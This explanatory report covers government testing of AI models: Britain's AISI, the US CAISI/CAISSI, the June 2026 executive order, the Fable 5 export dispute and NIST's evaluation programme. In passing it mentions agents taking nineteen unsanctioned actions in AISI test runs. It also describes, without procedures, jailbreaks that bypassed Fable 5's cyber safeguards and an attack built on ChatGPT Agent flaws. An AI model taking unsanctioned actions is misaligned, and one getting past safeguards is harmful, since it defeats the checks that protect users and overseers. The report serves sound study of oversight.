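# Government-backed testing of AI models, and what independent testing can and cannot establish

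## What model testing is and why governments promote it

AI model testing means running an AI model on prepared tasks and recording what it does, in order to judge what it can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its safeguards work. The companies that build models routinely test them. Governments have also become involved since 2023. Some test models with their own staff, and others provide test facilities, support outside testers or require developers to test. Much of this work concerns the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

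In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce had to decide whether to believe a company's claim that its new model was safe to release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with what it called its strongest safeguards yet against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the protections across a wide range of harmful requests. Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrower way round them. On 12 June it sent a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using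 Fable 5 and its sister product Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone.

With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic therefore argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. That may well be right, but the company was testing its own claim. Anthropic then trained an extra filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old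 and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Tests could show Lutnick whether the bypass worked and how often the new filter stopped it, but not how much remaining risk to accept. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act.

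### Models and systems

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in two different systems. A **model** is the trained network, the large file of numbers that turns an input into an output. A **system** is the model together with the tools, instructions, filters and monitoring through which people use it. Anthropic sold the model to the public with strong filters as Fable 5, and released it with fewer filters as Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 "can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert", but that Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capability. Both claims can be true because the second describes the model with its strong filters in place.

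European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other companies can build such a model into many products. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain that the model deserves separate attention because training fixes its capabilities, every system built on it inherits them, and examining a single application cannot reveal them all. Filters are easier to change. Anthropic added one to Fable 5 within about two weeks, after which any earlier measurement of Fable 5's safeguards was out of date.

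Testing is even harder when the system is an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using software such as a browser or a file store. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that tests of agents also measure the wording of the prompt, the settings and the software environment, so a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software and have little to do with the model's ability. A successful result can also mislead, as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, illustrated in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) with the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may find it correct and miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

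### Four kinds of test

A **capability test** measures what a model can do when the tester tries to make it succeed. For example, a tester might give a model the manual for a broken washing machine, photographs of the parts and as many attempts as it needs, and see whether it finds the fault. In AISI's capability tests on cyber tasks, success at apprentice level rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement of AISI's first trends report.

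In a **safeguard test**, the tester tries to get harmful help from a system to see whether its refusals, filters and monitoring stop the attempt. For example, a tester might pose as a fifteen-year-old and try different excuses to get a shopping assistant to order vodka. The effort needed to get past the safeguards is one measure of their strength. According to one announcement, the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. A good safeguard test also counts the harmless requests that the system refuses, because a filter that blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably innocent, and it admits that the filter it added in June interrupts ordinary programming work more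 often.

A **propensity test** measures how often a model does something unwanted when nobody has asked for it. For example, a tester might ask an assistant a hundred times for the cheapest flight to Rome and count how often it also buys travel insurance. Capability tests sometimes reveal such behaviour by accident. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten capability evaluation runs. Such a count is a warning that the behaviour occurs, but a poor estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the tester gave the agents very different tasks.

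An **uplift trial** compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. For example, a trial might take forty people who have never baked bread and give half of them a chatbot and the other half only cookbooks and a search engine. A baker would then score the loaves without knowing who made which. The comparison group matters most, because some beginners would have managed anyway. Uplift is easy to confuse with capability, which is what a model can do on its own. The British announcement reports both that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and that they help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. Only evidence from people doing laboratory work can support the second finding, because a model may answer questions correctly and still explain a procedure badly.

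These terms clarify much of the June dispute. Amazon probed a safeguard and found a gap. Anthropic replied by comparing the capabilities of several models and claimed that the gap exposed little of value. The two results do not conflict, because they address different questions.

All four kinds of test differ from a risk assessment, which identifies possible harms in advance, estimates how likely and severe they are, and determines which are acceptable. El Filali and Bedar describe testing as the empirical half of the work, used to find out whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions.

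### Audit, certification and accreditation

Testing produces evidence about a model. People often confuse it with three other activities, which check a claim or the person who makes it. An **audit** checks whether a developer's claim or procedure meets a stated standard. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company ran every test it promised and kept the records, without running the model. **Certification** is a formal statement that a product, procedure or person meets a standard. **Accreditation** is an authority's formal recognition that a tester or auditor is competent.

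A yearly car inspection involves testing, certification, accreditation and auditing. The mechanic tests the brakes, and the garage certifies that the car meets the legal standard. An authority has accredited the garage to do this work, and an inspector audits it from time to time to check that the mechanics follow the procedure. All of this depends on the standard being sound. If the approved method for measuring brakes were useless, an accredited garage would issue valid certificates for dangerous cars.

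The standard for auditing AI models is still being developed. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the Trump administration. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for minimum standards on internal controls is a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. It is also unclear from the phrase "monitor model safety" whether the auditors will test any models or only check paperwork.

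Tests and audits differ by who carries them out. In **first-party** testing, the developer tests its own product, as Anthropic did when it compared Fable 5 with other models. A **second-party** tester has a stake in the product as a customer or business partner. Britain's Ministry of Defence was a second-party tester when it worked with a company named Advai to compare models from several suppliers before buying, as the Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes. Amazon, which offers Claude to its cloud customers, also fits this category best. A **third-party** tester, such as CAISI or AISI, neither makes the product nor acts for a buyer of it. These labels describe roles and only partly indicate a tester's independence, which is a matter of degree.

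### The reasons governments give

Governments do not want to depend on developers' assessments of their own products. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI Model Registries* that governments had to rely on whatever developers chose to volunteer, while makers of drugs, chemicals and nuclear devices had to register their products and supply safety information. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that the government is building the scientific capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". AP compares model testing to the work of the US road-safety agency, which drives cars with dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is useful partly because it shows a difference in access. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, whereas AISI sees models before their release under voluntary agreements with the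 developers, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports, so a developer can withdraw.

Another reason is that testing for some risks requires knowledge that only a state holds. To judge whether a model would help with a serious attack on a power grid, a tester needs to know how such attacks work, and much of that is secret. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order also asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration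 finalizes AI framework, official says*. Some developers accept the argument for state involvement. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, as saying that testing for national-security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with.

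Outside scientists cannot check whether a classified benchmark measures what it should. The argument also applies only to tests that depend on secrets, so it does not justify a government testing whether a chatbot handles insurance claims properly. The order did not settle what happens after a bad result, either. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the export directive took Fable 5 off the market until Commerce had, in Lutnick's word, approved it.

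Buyers also need testing because they cannot tell good models from bad ones, and every supplier claims to have a good one. The Defence AI Centre, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, has a pilot platform called the AI Model Arena that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security on tasks drawn from defence work. Suppliers get feedback, and the ministry gets a shortlist, with fuller tests to follow before anyone deploys a model. The centre says it also wants to speed up the adoption of AI and help smaller British firms compete. Many such programmes share this motive, which is in some tension with the aim of telling good models from bad ones, because a government that tests in order to buy faster has a reason to want good results.

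Finally, testers lack common methods, so two laboratories can test the same model and publish results that aren't comparable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency to which CAISI belongs, has two efforts to address this. One is its AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) described in a July road map. Researchers can voluntarily submit models for testing with the same metrics and scoring. The tests use data that the developers have never seen, because published test questions may have been in a model's training data. The first three tasks cover only image analysis, according to NIST.

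NIST's other project is based on the view that one test cannot suit everyone. Its August 2026 draft framework gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as technical staff, which suggests that it expects people who cannot run tests themselves to rely on evaluation reports.

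### Origins and ways to act

Britain set up its institute in 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, and the Biden administration announced an American counterpart within NIST that November. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the American institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it test major new models before and after their public release. The agreements were voluntary, as are the later ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute. The American one was renamed CAISI and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

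Governments can get models tested in four ways, which they can combine, and running an institute is one of them. Placing legal duties on developers is the rarest in Schwab and colleagues' survey of twenty jurisdictions, which excludes the United States and China. Of those twenty, only the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. El Filali and Bedar observe that the EU law requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not define them.

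| Way to act | What the government does | Example | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models itself | Employs testers and negotiates access to models | AISI and CAISSI | Government staff |
| Provide facilities | Supplies hidden data, common scoring or a test platform | NIST's AI Technology Evaluation; the AI Model Arena | The public facility, on models that developers or suppliers submit |
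| Accredit or fund testers | Recognises outside testers as competent, or pays for their work | NIST's accreditation of testing laboratories in other fields | Private or academic laboratories |
| Require tests by law | Obliges the developer to have its model tested | Article 55 of the EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer, or a tester it hires |

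## Government institutes that test models before release

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISSI, formerly CAISI, test AI models before they are released. Neither has the legal power to demand access to a model. Every test therefore starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer, and the terms limit what the testers can learn.

### How a pre-release test works

The agreement determines what the institute may examine and when. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluation before release, further assessment after release and some targeted research (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Assessment after release is useful because developers keep changing products that people are already using, as Anthropic did when it added another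 filter to Fable 5.

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or removed. Capability tests often need this, because if a model refuses to write attack code, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. A safeguard test needs the complete product with every filter running. An institute that receives only a version with weakened or missing safeguards can measure what the model can do, but not how well the public version would resist misuse. The early copy may also differ from the one the developer sells, because training and filtering can continue until the launch.

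The institute also has to bring in specialists, because someone who knows how to run a language model may not know whether its advice on growing a virus would work. In November 2024 the American institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to draw on people from other agencies. Its founding members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department, for example, owns the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, where physicists can write hard questions about those weapons and recognise dangerous answers.

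The testers report to the developer, ideally while it can still change the product. In September 2025, OpenAI described how CAISI's testers had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user, and had built an attack on them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Private reporting suits flaws like these, because the developer can reproduce the attack, repair the product and test again. It is harder to act on a finding that a model is very good at breaking into networks. The developer can't quickly remove a skill, so it has to choose between adding filters, restricting who gets the model and delaying it, and under a voluntary agreement that choice stays with the company.

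Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. The institute may publish its own report, or the developer may mention the results in the documents it releases with the model. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic, the company under examination, told the public how highly CAISI's researchers rated its safeguards. A developer has much more reason to repeat a favourable verdict than a poor one.

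### CAISI and its agreements

The American institute has changed its priorities along with its names. The Commerce Department removed "safety" from its name in June 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate, which gives a fair idea of those priorities. Staff are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examine foreign models for backdoors and hidden influence, and act as industry's main point of contact in the government.

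The same mandate requires the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties conflict with testing, because an office that is supposed to help American companies succeed abroad has a reason to hesitate before announcing that one of their products is dangerous.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with three more large developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. By then, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That total shows that the centre has experience, but not how thorough its testing is, since one evaluation might be a single benchmark and another might be weeks of work by specialists.

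CAISI has done this work with little money and unstable leadership. The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was new in the post when CAISI announced the May agreements, and he resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. OpenAI may be sincere, but it may also be cheaper for a company to deal with one competent national tester than with many different state rules.

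### What a published evaluation contains

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, by 27 July. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The institutes published their first results on 23 July, too late for a true pre-release test but before the weights were public.

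NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing milestones that range from a simple crash to "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the best model with public weights at cyberattacks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

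For the other test, the institutes used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and 32 steps between the first foothold and the goal. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
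| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |

The institutes concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders, that setting off alarms carried no penalty, and that the designers had deliberately left a path to the goal. The institutes also ran only a selection of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' scores.

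The comparison measures capability well, but it does not establish which model is more dangerous. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore prefer Kimi K3, even though it is less capable, if the American models refuse to help. Settling the question would require testing the American products' safeguards.

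The Kimi K3 report gives the tasks, the number of attempts, the scores and the weaknesses of the method, none of which seems likely to help an attacker. CAISI has published similar work, mostly on Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's fell behind "across almost every benchmark", as MeriTalk reported. NIST (2025) also found security shortcomings and censorship. Lutnick welcomed the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November 2025, and an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

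These assessments do more than promote American products. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but it also found the model more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. American models now appear in such reports mainly for comparison, whereas in late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. One likely reason is that the centre could lose access to an American company's next model if it reported publicly on the current one, while Moonshot and DeepSeek don't give it early access.

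In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a government directive restricting CAISI, according to Gizmodo. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and in November the Associated Press still described publication as halted. But the centre still published its Kimi K3 assessment in July and updated it on 12 August. The centre's website also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, which its Chinese developer released on 16 June.

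Political control has tightened as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre influence and money. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal effort. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but the centre has an acting director and a budget of $10 million, so it would find it hard to resist pressure to change one.

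### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The order that Trump signed on 2 June created a separate, classified route for testing models. He had almost signed an earlier version, but on 21 May he called off an Oval Office event with technology executives because he disliked the text, according to PBS News. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry leaders had phoned him. Officials then reportedly edited the order to address the industry's concerns (Pillsbury, 2026).

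Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified benchmarks of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, runs the benchmarks, and its director decides on the designation in consultation with other national-security officials. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives 1 August as the deadline for the benchmarks and the threshold for designation.

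If the model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes "before developers plan to release the models to other trusted partners". These partners are outside organisations that receive a model before the public does, as selected software defenders did with Mythos 5. In return, the government has to protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by its own staff, under conditions that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists.

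Thirty days is less than some in the industry expected, according to PBS News. It is not much time for a thorough test. Ten testers working eight hours a day would work about 1,760 hours in a month with 22 working days. The teams that attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch spent longer than that and still missed the gap that Amazon found. The NSA can assign more testers or automate much of the work, but some problems emerge only after long use.

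The order is also narrow. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes it as a cybersecurity measure that also covers defending government networks and prosecuting misuse. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing toxins would fall below its threshold. CAISI, which leads the government's unclassified evaluations, remains responsible for such risks.

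The order rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. Ropes & Gray (2026) call the scheme "voluntary in form" but note that it creates lasting arrangements, with classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. They also describe it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing models before deployment, which overlooks CAISI's agreements of a month earlier. Their doubt about how voluntary the scheme is is better supported, because the directive against Fable 5 showed that the government has other ways to take a product off the market. Any developer considering whether to decline will take that into account.

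### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official announced the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went over it with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that three people familiar with the discussions told reporters there was no plan to publish it. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the details.

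Protect Democracy, an American non-profit organisation, asked for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to withhold them only under the law's exemptions. It also asked which companies took part, on what terms and under what legal authority. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) gave the agencies 20 working days to respond. The organisation sued on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government considered necessary for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with the programme.

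The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still refused to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, sent the refusal in a letter of 30 October. The office had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page.

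The government did have to supply an index describing what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index, which contains more information than one might expect:

- The framework is a seven-page document with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and the date 31 July 2026.
- For the legal authority behind the programme, the government pointed to a seven-page draft of the order, dated 24 May. That was three days after Trump had declined to sign the previous version.
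- The other 28 records are emails to AI developers and one letter from Commerce. They name the trusted partners that the government had cleared to receive a covered model before its release.

The earliest of those 28 records is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were apparently clearing recipients before they had finished the rules. The index omits the names of the models and the partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

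### The case for secrecy and the case against

The government claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That is plausible for part of the material. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn which weaknesses the agency takes most seriously. If it published a threshold, a developer might arrange to score just below it. Thieves who knew the names of the trusted partners would know where to look for a powerful hacking tool. The government also says that it drew those names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. Because the programme is voluntary, companies may stop supplying their lists if the names are published.

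None of this explains why the procedure has to be secret. A developer or citizen might reasonably want to know who makes the decision, how long it takes, whether a company can contest it and what happens if a model does badly. The American government publishes its criteria for granting security clearances but keeps individual files secret, and it could do the same for AI models. The Office of the National Cyber Director maintains that it cannot separate any part of the seven pages for release. The pages may consist largely of sensitive numbers, but outsiders cannot check.

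Besides national security and a law on sharing cybersecurity information, the government relies on an exemption for internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. That exemption suits a draft order well, but it looks weak for the finished framework, which officials have already gone through with the companies that will use it.

Secrecy creates problems even for people who favour testing. Companies outside the process cannot prepare for it, and America's allies cannot compare it with their own. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". That warning could also apply to the government's tests. A declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the lawsuit quotes a critic who fears that a process run at the White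 House's discretion could become permanent before outsiders have any say in it.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and claims that the executive is now choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The index supports the claim about customers, at least for the period before release, because it lists messages about partners the government had cleared. The claim about products is harder to prove, since the order gives the government no veto and the index contains no record of a refusal. But if the government did favour one company over another, nobody outside the process could find out.

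Some critics also object to the framework's scope, which by Protect Democracy's account excludes models with public weights. Mark MacCarthy, cited in the same declaration, argued in August that the review should cover them. The exclusion matters because Kimi K3, which has public weights, has some of the capabilities that the order is meant to catch. However, a voluntary American programme could hardly bind a Chinese company, and CAISI tested Kimi K3 without such a programme.

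### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023, and became an institute that November, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it told staff to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The change resembles the American one a few months later, but AISI still works on problems that have little to do with foreign enemies, such as how agents behave without instructions and how long safeguards hold up against a determined attacker.

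The British institute, AISI, is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million a year. By 2025 AISI employed more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies and universities. The money pays for people who can build a simulated network or run a laboratory trial, and for computing time, since a model may need many long attempts at a task before a tester can judge it.

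AISI has no more power over developers than CAISI does. In its 2024 account of its methods, it stressed that it is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe. Companies decide what to release, but they have reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testing at public expense and can mention it when they launch a product. The arrangement works as long as AISI's findings are useful and not too embarrassing. A company that expected a damning public report could give the testers less time or a less capable version of its model.

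AISI gives developers detailed findings and keeps its most sensitive tasks secret. It publicly releases research, results on some individual models and a trends report that pools findings from many models. It also gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. Outsiders can use Inspect to repeat the public parts of AISI's work or to test a model AISI has never examined. They cannot repeat the secret parts, but they can see how the testing software works.

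### How the arrangements compare

| | CAISSI | Review under the June order | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Main topics | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; safeguards; behaviour of agents |
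| What the public sees | Recently, mainly assessments of Chinese models | The order, but not the framework | Research, some model results, pooled trends and test software |

The row on legal power does not show an important difference between the United States and Britain. The American government can put pressure on developers by other means, such as export controls, and most of the leading developers are American. Britain has little comparable leverage over them and relies more on its skill at testing.

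AISI also relies on American permission. The June ban on foreign nationals using Fable 5, read literally, applied to the British officials who had helped to test the model's safeguards. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, so the question of an exception for allied testers hardly arose. But a future directive could leave a model running in the United States and still bar AISI from using it, even if AISI had signed an agreement with the developer.

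## Public programmes that offer tests and train testers

AISI and CAISI mostly examine large general-purpose models and concentrate on security threats. Most organisations that use AI need different tests. A hospital wants to know whether its chatbot tells junior doctors the right dose, and a physics laboratory wants to know whether any model can read its measurements. Several public programmes help answer such questions by running a shared test, introducing businesses to private testing firms, or checking that those firms are competent.

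| Programme | What a participant hands over | Who runs the test | Who pays | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | A model, or a dataset with a task | NIST | NIST, which mentions no fee | Public scores under the submitter's name |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Access to a working application | A private testing firm | The application's owner, if the tester charges | Private results and a public case study |
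| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Evidence of a testing firm's competence | Nobody tests a model; a foundation assesses the firm | No fee for the firm | Recognition for 12 months |
| New York's Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Nothing | Scientists from the state | The state and its partners | Evidence for public officials |

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026, with the evaluation period due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The programme depends on **sequestered data**, test material that NIST keeps private so that no model can have trained on the answers. The developer submits a model, and NIST runs it on images the developer has never seen and returns a score.

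This protection has limits. A developer could submit many versions of a model and keep the changes that raised the score, which would gradually fit the model to the hidden questions without the developer reading any of them. The hidden images are also harder to protect when a company keeps its model on its own servers, because NIST would have to send them there. As with classified benchmarks, outsiders have to rely on the tester's own description of how it made and checked the answers.

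Participants can join as data providers or model providers. Data providers supply an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a task to perform on it. In return they learn how well leading models do the task, without having to build a test themselves. A hospital, for example, might offer scans that it cannot publish for privacy reasons. Model providers submit a model, which must work with NIST's programming interface, and learn how it performs and compares with others on the same data. According to NIST's *FAQs*, anyone who abides by the evaluation plan and the participation agreement may take part. NIST treats all submissions as controlled unclassified information, the American government's category for sensitive but not secret material. It supplies the infrastructure and does the scoring, and neither the FAQs nor the programme's road map mentions a fee.

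Willing participants may still have to wait. NIST plans four phases but gives no dates. In the first phase, it will accept only a "very limited number" of further tests and models while it practises working with outsiders. It chooses early datasets based on how easy they are to add and their likely benefit, and tests models in the order they arrive. It eventually wants a fully automated programme with hundreds of tasks.

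According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, NIST posts the results of every system that developers submit, with the name of the submitting organisation. It also promises a summary report at least once a year. Because every result is posted, a company cannot enter ten models and publish only the best score. But this rule may also deter companies that expect to do badly, in which case the leaderboard will leave out some of the models that buyers most want to compare.

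### The first three tests and their results

In all three opening tests, a model receives images and a question and must answer in text. They are capability tests of useful skills, unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks.

The smallest test concerns quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and might serve as parts of a quantum computer. To set one up, physicists adjust voltages and read a chart of how the device responds, which NIST (2026) calls an experimental "art". The model receives a small piece of such a chart and must estimate the probability that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. NIST has 641 of these pieces. An algorithm produced the correct answers from established physics, and four experts independently inspected them.

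The score is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. Suppose a picture shows a double dot, and a model puts 70% on double, 20% on single and 10% on none. Its errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares average about 0.05. A model that was certain of a wrong answer would score 0.67. Giving each option one third for every picture, without looking, would score 0.22 at worst.

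Another test comes from genetics, where laboratories use software that makes mistakes to find variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. The model gets an image of sequencing data and a list of variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST (2026) deliberately took the test's 10,000 images from difficult regions of the genome. The score is the average of the rate at which the model accepts faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and so would a model that accepted every list.

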